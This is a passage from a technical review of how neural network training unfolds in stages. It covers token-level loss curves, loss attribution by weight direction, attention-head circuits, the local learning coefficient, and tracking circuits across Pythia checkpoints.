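A fitted sigmoid always has a midpoint, so even a token whose loss declines in a straight line throughout training gets a learning time, though with a low sharpness. If the loss drops twice, the fit merges the two drops or favours the larger one. Michaud and colleagues' polygenic tokens suggest that double drops could be common. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid to extract the main drop from noisy data and do not claim that losses follow it exactly.

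Some of the reported agreement is therefore weak evidence for steps. The average of the fitted curves matches the aggregate loss, but any curves flexible enough to roughly follow each token's loss would also match it when averaged, because their errors largely cancel. The similarity of the pulses is also less surprising if they come from the fitted sigmoids, as the paper's formula implies. They can then differ only in height and width, and averaging over many tokens hides even those differences. For each of seven kinds of data, the average pulse had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with the overall average pulse (1 would mean the same shape), which is about what this procedure should produce.

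The data determine some features of the fit, including the distribution of learning times. The sharpness can also take any value, so the fitted drops could have been very wide or could have widened steadily through training. The raw losses offer more direct support. The paper plots 50 of them, five from each tenth of training, and they show localised drops amid heavy noise. But the researchers picked these tokens for their strong signal, so the sample can't be used to estimate how many tokens behave this way.

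The arithmetic problems give clearer evidence. Each problem had a single answer token, and the loss on that token typically started at the level of guessing and fell to almost zero over a limited stretch of training. When all ten levels of difficulty were equally common, the average loss fell in a nearly straight line. So the mix of difficulties affects the shape of the curve, and the method does not automatically produce a power law.

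A better test on real text would fit three curves (a sigmoid, a power law and a curve with several drops) to the losses at half of the checkpoints, then compare how well each predicts the other half. Wang and colleagues have released the losses for a million tokens, so other researchers could run this test. The success of the data selection does not show which curve fits best, because the selection only requires knowing roughly when a token's loss falls. A second selection method in the same paper modelled each text sample's loss as a power law and achieved a similar speed-up of about 12 per cent.

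Yizhou Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* offers a rival explanation for the smooth curve. It attributes a power law in training time to the softmax, which converts logits into probabilities, and to the way the loss is calculated from those probabilities. In this account, part of the loss falls as training time to the power −1/3, so eight times as much training halves that part. If this is right, a power law could arise without a wide spread of learning times.

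### Splitting the loss by direction in weight space

Even a single token's loss can hide sudden changes. If an update improves one skill the token depends on and damages another, the two effects may cancel. Kangaslahti and colleagues try to separate them with a method called POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation). It divides each change in a token's loss among directions in weight space, where a direction is a fixed combination of changes to the network's weights. Leaving out a correction for curvature, the formula is

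change due to direction b ≈ (slope of the token's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

Suppose a token's loss has a slope of −2 along one direction and +1 along another, and an update moves the weights by 0.10 along the first and 0.15 along the second. The first movement changes the loss by −0.20 and the second by +0.15, so the loss falls by only 0.05, a quarter of the drop the first movement alone would have caused.

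Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply, adding new ones as training went on, and discarded any along which the average loss rose. For each remaining direction, they added up each token's changes in loss over time and grouped the tokens with similar curves.

They first tried this on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer depend on a carry, such as the tens digit in 128 + 345, which includes a 1 carried from the units. The researchers checked whether any group consisted mainly of such digits. They also counted the groups with a "hidden breakthrough", a break that came after step 1,000, by which point the aggregate loss had flattened out.

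| What the groups were based on | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens' ordinary losses | 0.514 | 0% |
| Changes due to individual weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 0.973 | 35.5% |

With random numbers, nearly half of the tens and hundreds digits need a carry anyway, so grouping by ordinary loss barely separated the digits that need a carry from those that don't. POLCA separated them almost perfectly. This is good evidence that ordinary loss doesn't show distinctions that matter for how the network learns.

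The evidence that the hidden changes are sudden is weaker. Random directions found the carries nearly as well but revealed few hidden breakthroughs, so the number of breakthroughs depends heavily on the choice of directions. The definition of a breakthrough also relies on the formula used to date the breaks in BERT, so a group counts if its point of greatest acceleration comes after step 1,000 on average, even if the curve has no steep drop there.

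In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions had at least one group of words with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The average loss on such groups fell smoothly, while the part due to a single direction changed abruptly. Along another direction, the loss on appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them) moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases, such as items in a list. POLCA is meant to reveal this kind of cancellation.

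The method needs closely spaced checkpoints. Kangaslahti and colleagues used one every 200 steps for the Wikipedia model, five times as often as Pythia's regular checkpoints. They note that checkpointing this often may be impractical for large models.

### A sudden drop in a token's loss is still behaviour

The loss on one token is more specific than the average loss, but it still measures only the network's output. Michaud and colleagues define a quantum as a computational module inside the network. A sudden drop in loss does not show that such a module has just formed.

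Suppose that a network has only two possible answers, and that one head's contribution to the logit difference between them starts at 0.01 and doubles every 1,000 steps. The loss on the right answer is 0.69 at the start, 0.55 after 5,000 steps, and 0.07 after 8,000. Anyone who saw only the loss would date the change to between steps 5,000 and 8,000, but the head's contribution grew at the same proportional rate throughout.

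POLCA gets closer to the network's internals because it tracks how the weights move. But one of its directions can involve weights in every layer, so it does not identify a particular head or neuron. Researchers have to measure the circuit itself to show that it changed while the loss curve stayed smooth.

### Circuits that change while accuracy rises smoothly

*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) did this in a small transformer with two attention layers followed by a classifier. The network received four items, each followed by its label, and then had to label a fifth item, the query. There were three tasks, each with its own random assignment of labels to 64 classes of item. All the examples in one input came from the same task, but none matched the query, so the network could not copy the answer, as an induction head would. It had to work out from the examples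 which task applied. The researchers call this in-context meta-learning.

The items are at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the labels at 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the query at 9. The researchers tracked three measures in each layer:

- bigram attention: the attention from the query to itself
- label attention: the total attention from the query to the four labels
- chunk attention: the average attention from each label to the item just before it

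With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three jumps, and the measures changed sharply at each of them. The network went through three circuits:

| Circuit | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-context | Bigram | Bigram | 30–40% |
| Semi-context | Label | Bigram | About 75% |
| Full-context | Chunk | Label | 100% |

The non-context circuit does not use the examples. It can retrieve the query's label in each of the three tasks but cannot determine which task applies, so it is correct about a third of the time. The full-context circuit first combines each item with its label. The query then attends to these pairs, which identify the task.

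The semi-context circuit attends to the labels without their items, and it is less obvious why that helps. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simpler version that has two tasks and K classes, each with its own label. The query then has two possible labels, one per task. The examples never include the query's class, so its correct label cannot appear among them. If one of the two candidates does appear, the answer must be the other one. The chance of this is 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the network guesses, so

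accuracy = 0.5 + 2/(K − 1)

The formula predicts 79 per cent accuracy for 8 classes, 63 per cent for 16 and 56 per cent for 32. The researchers then trained networks with a mask that left only the attention belonging to this circuit, and the accuracies matched the predictions almost exactly. This is much stronger evidence than a match in timing, because it shows the circuit can produce this accuracy without the others. The formula also explains why networks with 128 or 256 classes skipped the middle stage, since the semi-context circuit is barely better than guessing with that many classes.

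When Minegishi and colleagues gave each layer two heads, accuracy rose much more smoothly, without the separate jumps. One head ended up with a pattern like the non-context circuit and the other with a pattern like the full-context circuit. At around step 30,000, the second head's bigram attention rose sharply in the second layer while its label attention was high in the first layer. The head was passing through the semi-context pattern, but this change was not visible in the accuracy curve.

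In this case, the loss is smooth because the heads work in parallel, so one can keep contributing while the other changes. The smoothness does not come from averaging over tokens that the network learns at different times, so tracking individual tokens might miss such a change too.

The evidence for the two-head network is more limited than for the single-head one because it consists only of attention patterns, which do not show how much each head contributed to the answers as it changed. A jump in attention may also have a gradual cause, as in Reddy's formula for induction. Still, the example shows that the accuracy curve can be smooth even when what the heads attend to changes rapidly.

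Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the same may happen in large language models. They found that attention in GPT-2 XL resembles the full-context circuit when the model classifies film reviews, with chunk attention strongest in early layers and label attention in later ones. However, they examined only the finished model, so their result doesn't show whether the pattern developed suddenly.

### Different predictions at the same loss

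The aggregate loss can also hide differences between two copies of a model. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a 77-million-parameter language model for 5,000 steps. At selected checkpoints, they copied the model, changed the copy's weights by a nominal size of 0.00001, and continued training both versions on the same data in the same order.

The model was most sensitive to this change at the step 2,000 checkpoint. After 200 more steps, the two versions predicted a different most likely next token in 35.7 per cent of cases and gave different answers to 16.2 per cent of benchmark questions, but their validation losses were almost the same. On 200 questions from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, their answers differed on 28, yet both scored 56 per cent. Each question has two options, so each version must have been right on 14 of those 28.

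The same change at step 4,000 had little effect and altered none of the PIQA answers. In a longer test, the two versions' top predictions differed about 27 per cent of the time 1,000 steps after a change at step 2,000, compared with 1 to 1.5 per cent after a change at step 4,000. The loss curve was smooth at both points. Two more seeds also had sensitive and stable checkpoints, though at different steps, and in one of them the sensitive checkpoint responded much less strongly.

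Liu and colleagues attribute the stable loss to near-ties between tokens. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a slight change can reverse their order. The loss on the correct token then moves only between 0.67 and 0.71, and over many tokens the increases and decreases largely cancel. The differences matter more when the model writes text, because one changed word alters the context for everything after it. Starting from step 2,000, the two versions hardly ever produced identical texts.

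The effect was much smaller in OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, where about 2.3 per cent of top predictions changed. This figure is not directly comparable with the small model's 35.7 per cent, because that came from its most sensitive checkpoint, but the two results give little reason to expect such large differences in bigger models.

These results show that two models with the same loss can make different predictions, but not that they use different circuits. When two options are nearly tied, the top prediction can change even if every head keeps its function. To test whether the circuits also differ, researchers would have to compare the two models' heads, for example by ablating the same heads in each.

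## The local learning coefficient as a marker of internal stages

Two copies of a model can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so researchers have looked for another number to plot against training steps that depends on both how the network is built and how well it predicts. One candidate is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how freely the weights at a checkpoint can vary before the loss rises. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced it as a measure of a network's complexity, along with a way to estimate it that doesn't depend on the network's final algorithm. It is less clear how reliably changes in the LLC correspond to changes in circuits, and most of the evidence comes from small networks.

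### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

Around a minimum of the loss, some weights have a loss only slightly above the lowest value. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. This volume shrinks as ε falls, and the LLC, written λ, is the exponent that says how fast:

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

Here c is a constant. In some cases the volume also contains a power of log(1/ε), which changes too slowly to affect λ.

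Suppose a network has a single weight w and its loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). This interval has a width of 2ε^(1/2), and the LLC is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4.

| ε | Width for w² | Width for w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

When ε shrinks by a factor of 100, the first width shrinks by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of only about 3.2. A lower LLC means there are more ways to change the weights with almost no effect on the loss, and researchers call such a landscape more degenerate.

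Making the loss steeper by a constant factor doesn't change the LLC. If the loss is 100w² instead of w², the set of weights with loss below ε is ten times narrower at every ε, but its width still shrinks as ε^(1/2), so the LLC is still 1/2. When the loss is a sum of separate terms for each weight, their contributions to the LLC add up, so a loss of w₁² + w₂² + w₃² has an LLC of 3/2. If the third weight has no effect, the LLC is 1, and it is also 1 for w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴. A network with d weights that all behave like w² has an LLC of d/2, so twice the LLC is a rough count of the weights that matter. Measures based on curvature can't distinguish a w⁴ weight from an unused one, because the curvature at the minimum is zero for both.

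The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can produce the same predictions. The theory concerns Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to regions of weights in light of the data. With n examples, most of the probability goes to the region with the lowest free energy:

free energy ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

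Suppose solution B has a loss 0.02 lower than solution A but an LLC 20 higher. With 5,000 examples, B has an advantage of 100 from its lower loss but a penalty of about 170 from its higher LLC, so the theory favors A. With 20,000 examples, the advantage is 400 and the penalty is about 198, so the theory favors B. The switch comes at about 9,100 examples. The theory therefore predicts sudden moves from a simple solution to a more accurate and more complex one as the number of examples grows. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, though, and a training step is not an extra example, so the prediction applies to ordinary training only by analogy.

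### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. The usual estimator instead samples weights near the checkpoint and records how much worse they do:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

The sampler draws weights w with a probability proportional to

exp[−nβ × loss(w) − (γ/2) × (distance from w to the checkpoint)²]

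The first term makes weights with a low loss more likely to be sampled, and the inverse temperature, nβ, controls the strength of this effect. The second term keeps the samples near the checkpoint, and γ sets how tightly. Researchers draw the samples using stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise at each step.

The single-weight example shows why this recovers the exponent. When γ is zero and the loss is w², the sampled weights have an average loss of 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. When the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), and the same multiplication gives 1/4.

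In practice γ is not zero, and the estimate then depends on steepness after all. For a loss of aw², the formula gives

estimate = a × nβ / (2a × nβ + γ)

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets nβ to 21.7 and γ to 100 for a small language model. With these settings, the estimated LLC for a one-weight loss of aw² is 0.15 when a is 1 and 0.49 when a is 100, but the true value is 1/2 in both cases. The estimate therefore undercounts weights that have a weak effect on the loss. This may be one reason the estimates for the language model, which has about 3 million weights, change by only tens during training. If each weight contributed w² to the loss, the true LLC would be 1.5 million.

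The other settings can also spoil an estimate. If γ is too small, the sampler may move to weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate can turn negative. If the steps are too large, the estimate diverges, and if they are too small, it doesn't settle before sampling ends. Settings that work late in training can fail earlier, so Hoogland and colleagues checked theirs at several checkpoints. They also reused the same random noise and batches at every checkpoint, which made the curve smoother. For the language model, they ran 20 chains of 200 steps per checkpoint, which took about 200 GPU-hours in total.

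More basically, the LLC is defined at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training is rarely at one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates anyway, and they call the reason an open problem. Researchers can check the estimator on deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions, because they can compute the LLC of these networks exactly. In such a test, *From Global to Local* (2025) found that samplers that adapt their step size to each weight gave the best estimates. Researchers don't know the exact LLC of transformers, so a comparison between checkpoints estimated with the same settings is more reliable than any single value.

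### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer, similar to the small models that gave Olsson and colleagues their strongest evidence about induction heads. They estimated the LLC throughout training and marked the end of a stage wherever the curve levelled off. To find these points, they smoothed the curve and computed its slope against the logarithm of the training step, then looked for places where the slope was zero, or where it came closest to zero and was within a set tolerance of it. They reason that the LLC should stay level while the network remains near one kind of solution and change while the network moves to another.

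| Stage | Ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | It learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | It learned common short sequences and began to use position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
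| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

The stages cover the whole run, so any change in the model falls inside one of them. A better test is whether changes start or finish at the boundaries, and two of them do. The model's predictions came closest to bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another, around the end of LM1. Deleting the encoding of each token's position barely affected the loss until the same point, then raised it by increasing amounts.

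The induction circuit's development matches the stage boundaries less closely. The two previous-token heads strengthened through both LM3 and LM4. Near the start of LM2, the future induction heads had already begun to read from the residual stream directions that the previous-token heads write to, more than 5,000 steps before the heads showed their characteristic attention patterns. The patterns therefore became visible during LM3 and LM4, but the circuit began to form well before then.

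The slight fall in LM3 is also unexplained. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that it may involve interaction between heads, but did not trace it to any component. They found stages LM1 to LM4 in all five seeds they tested, which differed in both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the change of −1.57 is probably not just noise in a single run. LM5 was less consistent and split further in three of the five seeds. The comparison across seeds covers the loss and the LLC but not the heads, so it is stronger evidence that the curve is regular than that it matches the circuit.

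The number of stages also depends on the researchers' choices, which they list: checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether to take the slope against steps or their logarithm. Once these are fixed, the procedure needs no human judgement, and it found boundaries that were hard to see in the language model's loss.

The title of an earlier version of the paper said that degeneracy "drives" stagewise development. The final title replaces "drives" with "and", which suits the evidence better because Hoogland and colleagues observed the LLC and the model's development together without intervening on either. They describe the evidence as suggestive and leave the question of cause to future work.

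### Stages in which the LLC falls

The paper's second model has about 50,000 weights. It received several input-output pairs from a noisy linear function and had to predict the output for a new input.

| Stage | Ends at step | Change in LLC | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | +21.4 | It learned to predict zero, the best guess without examples |
| LR2 | 40,000 | +149 | It learned to use the examples |
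| LR3 | 126,000 | −12.3 | It became worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −44.1 | The same decline continued, and more weights shrank to zero |
| LR5 | 500,000 | +3.56 | Nothing significant found |

The same five stages appeared in all five seeds. The loss curve clearly shows the ends of LR1 and LR2, so the LLC adds the most information in the later stages. From step 40,000 to step 320,000, the loss fell by only 0.12, but the LLC fell by 56. Measures of curvature revealed only one of the four boundaries.

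Hoogland and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the long decline. In LR3 and LR4, many of the weights that rescale the residual stream just before the output shrank to nearly zero. If a network multiplies a number by zero, the later weights that act on that number no longer matter, and each such weight lowers the LLC. The output came to depend on only a few directions in the residual stream. They call this explanation a conjecture because the weights did not reach exactly zero and it is unclear how small they must be to have this effect.

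The decline in the LLC doesn't match the usual picture in singular learning theory, in which a network moves to solutions with lower loss and higher LLC. A fall in the LLC at nearly constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say that no theory yet fully explains such stages.

### One curve for each attention head

A single LLC for the whole network cannot show which head has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) adapts the measure in two ways. The weight-refined LLC samples only the weights of one component, such as a head, and holds the rest of the network fixed. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code. Combining the two gives the complexity of one head with respect to code alone.

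They used the same kind of two-layer model, with eight heads per layer. To classify the heads without the LLC, they ablated each one and looked at the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. The first layer had two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token and five multigram heads. The second layer had two induction heads and six multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps, such as "neither … nor".

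The heads' weight-refined LLC curves looked alike at the start of training and then diverged. When a clustering algorithm grouped the curves by their values over time, the groups matched the types of head. In the second layer, heads with a higher refined LLC had memorised more multigrams, while the induction heads, which follow one simple rule, had low values, as a measure of complexity should show. The match is less impressive for the rarer types, since their groups contained only one or two heads, and "multigram head" was the label for every head that fitted no other type. Wang and colleagues say that they could not have grouped the heads confidently from their final values alone.

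The two induction heads had almost the same data-refined LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher value on code. If that head specialises in code, removing it should hurt a different set of predictions. Consistent with this, removing it did the most harm to predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The LLC curves on code also suggested that this head formed several thousand steps after the other. When Wang and colleagues removed each head in turn, the in-context learning score improved at different times in training depending on which head remained. A single apparent transition in the whole model can therefore include two heads that form at separate times.

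### The multigram circuit

The refined LLC also led Wang and colleagues to a previously undescribed circuit. A one-layer transformer can learn only fairly simple multigrams, so they used text generated by such a model to measure how much each head of the two-layer model depended on simple multigrams. At first, the heads' refined LLCs on this text were similar to those on ordinary text. From around LM3, they fell relative to those on ordinary text, especially in the first layer's multigram heads. This was surprising, because ablations showed that these heads mattered for predicting multigrams throughout training.

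They hypothesised that each layer first memorises simple multigrams on its own, and that the first layer's heads then forget some of these and start passing information to heads in the second layer, which can handle more complex patterns. They tested this in several ways.

- **Ablation at two checkpoints.** At step 50,000, removing a certain first-layer head damaged the prediction of closing brackets, as did removing a certain second-layer head. At step 8,500, removing the first-layer head damaged a different set of multigrams.
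- **Patching one connection.** On artificial sentences with brackets, the researchers altered what the second-layer bracket head received from the first layer's multigram heads and left everything else alone. With nested brackets, the loss rose at the point in training where they expected the circuit to form. With a single pair, the effect was small by the end of training.
- **Overlap of directions.** During LM4, the second layer's multigram heads increasingly read from the directions to which the first layer's multigram heads write.

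The patching experiment is the most convincing because it tests the proposed connection directly and distinguishes a task that should need both layers from one that should not. Together, the tests give good evidence that the bracket head comes to depend on the first layer. They give less support to the wider claim that all the multigram heads form one circuit, which is supported mainly by the overlap of directions.

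The researchers used the LLC to decide where and when to look. The ablation and patching results do not depend on it. They also do not show that forgetting simple multigrams caused the refined LLC to fall, though that is a natural explanation.

Researchers have since applied the LLC and related methods to larger networks. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), these include Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers.

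### Exact formulas and a fall during grokking

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) proposes that a network that groks moves from a memorising solution with a high LLC to a generalising one with a low LLC. Both solutions have almost no training loss, so the one with the lower LLC has the lower free energy.

They studied modular addition in a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. This is simple enough for an exact formula. With a modulus of p and K hidden neurons, the LLC of a typical generalising solution is

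λ = ½ × K × (3p − 1)

Each neuron has 2p incoming weights, p for each of the two numbers, and p outgoing weights, for a total of 3p. One combination of these is redundant, because doubling the incoming weights quadruples the squared output, and dividing the outgoing weights by four cancels this. Each neuron therefore has 3p − 1 directions that affect the predictions, and each direction contributes 1/2 to the local learning coefficient. The formula holds only while K is small enough that the neurons do not duplicate one another.

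In experiments, the estimated LLC of the trained networks increased linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts. Networks of every width eventually generalised, so the increase with K means that a wide network's solution is not just a smaller network's solution plus unused neurons.

The formulas do not establish that the generalising solution has the lower LLC. For memorising solutions, Cullen and colleagues derive an upper limit of ½ × p × K, which is 27,136 when p = 53 and K = 1,024. The formula for the generalising solution gives 80,896. These figures aren't comparable, because the memorising formula treats the incoming weights as fixed and counts only the outgoing ones. Cullen and colleagues allow for the finished network using fewer distinct neurons, which would lower the generalising value, but the network would have to use fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 for that value to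 drop below the memorising limit.

The evidence that the LLC falls therefore comes from the measured curves. Cullen and colleagues trained networks with p = 53 and K = 1,024 from 100 seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. On average, the LLC peaked while the networks still generalised poorly, then declined as validation accuracy climbed. Training accuracy barely changed during the decline, so the LLC showed a change that the training curves did not.

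The average curvature of the loss, a simpler measure, did nearly as well as the LLC. It also peaked before the networks generalised and then fell. Only afterwards did the two differ, as the curvature began to rise while the LLC continued to fall. In the linear regression model, however, curvature had missed most of the boundaries, so these results don't establish how much the LLC adds in general.

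Cullen and colleagues did not track a circuit in these networks, so their curves connect the LLC to generalisation but not to any particular component. They also point out that the LLC, through the free energy formula, may indicate which of two solutions Bayesian inference would prefer, but doesn't predict when gradient descent will get from one to the other.

### List sorting and reinforcement learning

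*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses the LLC to follow how a network develops specialised components as it learns to sort lists of numbers. It reports that the typical gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists, and how much the gaps vary, determine which components develop.

In a set of informal experiments on list sorting, a one-layer transformer with a single head sorted perfectly by about step 100, and its LLC fell at around step 1,000 with no change in accuracy. With two heads, the LLC also began to fall at around step 1,000, just as the heads divided the range of numbers between them. The experimenters read the fall as a sign of this specialisation, but the LLC also fell, though less, in the single-head model, where no such division is possible. When they added noise to the training data, the two heads settled into opposite roles and the LLC did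 not fall. Specialisation and a fall in the LLC can therefore each occur without the other.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a toy problem in which an agent learns to reach a goal on a grid. In its first phase, the agent moved up or left with equal probability wherever it was. The estimated LLC in this phase was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 seeds. Networks that behaved the same way therefore had fairly similar values, though a spread of 20 per cent would hide small changes like the one in LM3.

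### A test on superposition

The sharpest criticism comes from an informal test that one experimenter posted online in 2026. It used a toy model of superposition, the storage of more features than a network has dimensions. The network must compress several features, most of them zero in any given example, into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. In some runs, the effective rank of its weights, roughly the number of dimensions it uses, stays at about 1.81 and then jumps to 2.00. Hoogland and colleagues support their method by citing earlier work on similar networks, which found that the LLC changed suddenly when the network switched from one way of encoding features to another.

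Only about 25 per cent of the 20 seeds showed the textbook plateau and jump. In runs with a clean jump, the local learning coefficient (LLC) was higher midway through the jump than at random points in the same run, which supports the original idea. The features had already emerged by about step 700, however, and the jump came later. The higher LLC coincided with the jump rather than with the emergence of the features.

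The experimenter then varied the sparsity, the share of features that are zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network kept only two features, one per dimension, and no such jump occurred. But the LLC drifted about three times as far over training as at the standard sparsity of 0.7. The experimenter concluded that drift in the LLC does not track the formation of circuits.

This is a single informal study of a tiny network, and a quarter of 20 seeds is only about five runs. The absence of a jump does not mean that nothing changed inside, because a network that ends with two features still has to learn them. With lower sparsity, more features are active in each example, which changes the size and shape of the loss. The estimator multiplies a difference in loss by a fixed number, so part of the larger drift could come from the scale of the task.

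The original papers also do not rely on drift. Hoogland and colleagues divide training at the plateaus of the LLC curve and do not claim that a larger change in the LLC means more circuit formation. In their language model, by far the largest changes came in LM1 and LM2, before the induction heads formed. Wang and colleagues compare the shapes of different heads' curves within one network. The test therefore counts against the looser claim that any movement in the LLC signals a new circuit, a claim the original results already gave reason to doubt.

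The low share of textbook runs is a more serious warning for the original method. The language model showed four stages with all five seeds, but other networks may vary far more between seeds, and a researcher who used only one would not see that variation. A fairer test of the method would apply the plateau rule to the runs at a sparsity of 0.3 and count how often the rule places a boundary where nothing in the network changes.

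## Circuits that reorganise while the behaviour stays the same

A curve such as the LLC can only suggest when to look inside a network. Researchers who track circuits look inside at many checkpoints, whether or not any curve has moved. In language models, they have found that circuits keep changing long after the behaviour has settled. Some attention heads stop performing a function and others take it up, even though accuracy barely changes. However, the methods for finding circuits are noisy, which can make a circuit appear to change when it hasn't.

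### How to track a circuit

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a task with paired prompts and a continuous score. For subject–verb agreement, the prompts might be "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet", and the score is how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is".
2. At each checkpoint, estimate how much each component, or each connection between two components, contributes to the score.
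3. Rank them and keep the smallest top-ranked set that passes a causal test. One such test feeds everything outside the set with activations from the other prompt and checks that most of the score survives.
4. Compare the sets from different checkpoints.

Step 2 is expensive if researchers patch every connection separately, because each one needs its own runs of the network on every prompt. They therefore estimate the effects from gradients, which takes a fixed number of passes through the network however many connections it has. The simplest version, edge attribution patching, uses

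estimated effect = (change in activation between the prompts) × (slope of the score with respect to that activation)

This estimate goes wrong when the score does not change in a straight line with the activation. Suppose the score is three times a neuron's activation but stops rising once the activation reaches 1. If the activation is 2 on one prompt and 0 on the other, patching lowers the score by 3. The slope at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope at several points between the two activations. At 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the slopes are 3, 3, 0 and 0, which average 1.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 in the activation gives the correct 3.

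Relevance patching (RelP) instead handles nonlinearity by freezing each nonlinear function at the value it took on the prompt, so the gradient passes through a locally linear copy of the network. All of these scores are still estimates, so step 3 includes a causal test.

For step 4, researchers often use the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one. This measure doesn't distinguish between a circuit losing components and replacing them. If a circuit shrinks from 42 neurons to 21, all of which were in the larger set, the similarity is 0.5, although no new neuron has joined. Dividing the overlap by the size of the smaller set instead gives 1.

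### Searching again or following a fixed set

Researchers can find the circuit once, in the finished model, and measure what the same components did at earlier checkpoints, rather than repeating the search at each one. Restricted loss does this for modular addition by using the finished network's key frequencies throughout training. Tracking a fixed set takes little compute and gives comparable numbers at every checkpoint. But it leaves out any component that helped produce the behaviour early in training and then stopped, so researchers can wrongly conclude that the earlier model had no mechanism for it.

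A fresh search can find those earlier components, but it can't show whether the later ones perform the same computation as those they replaced. Any error in the search will also look like turnover, and there is nothing to find at checkpoints where the model can't yet do the task.

A compromise is to fix the roles in the circuit and let different heads fill them at different checkpoints.

### The same algorithm with different heads

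Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, were the first to apply circuit tracking broadly. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and tested the behaviour of models with up to 12 billion. They used four tasks:

| Task | Example prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | Probability of verbs that agree, minus verbs that don't |
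| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Probability of 33 to 99, minus 00 to 32 |
| Gendered pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | Logit of "he", minus "she" |
| Name prediction | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | Logit of "Mary", minus "John" |

At each checkpoint, they ranked connections using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. They then considered sets of up to 5 per cent of all connections and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

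Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of training, and heads with the relevant functions formed at about the same time. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement in name prediction. Tigges and colleagues are "reasonably sure" that such heads are responsible for the gains. Their patching experiments are better evidence for this than the similar timing, because the models were all trained on data in the same order.

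In Pythia-160M, some heads changed function during training while the model's scores on the tasks stayed level. One head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which makes "12" more likely after "11", lost its function towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 gained it.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished model predicts names. Induction heads pick up the repeated name. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the name movers away from that name and towards the other one, while copy suppression heads lower the repeated name's logit. For each step, the researchers then calculated

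share of the step = effect of heads with the known role / effect of all heads that could act at that step

Tigges and colleagues recalculated which heads had each role at every checkpoint they tested. The shares were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that act directly on the output. None of them shifted dramatically when individual heads changed function, and the larger models gave similar results. They conclude that the algorithm persists while its components change.

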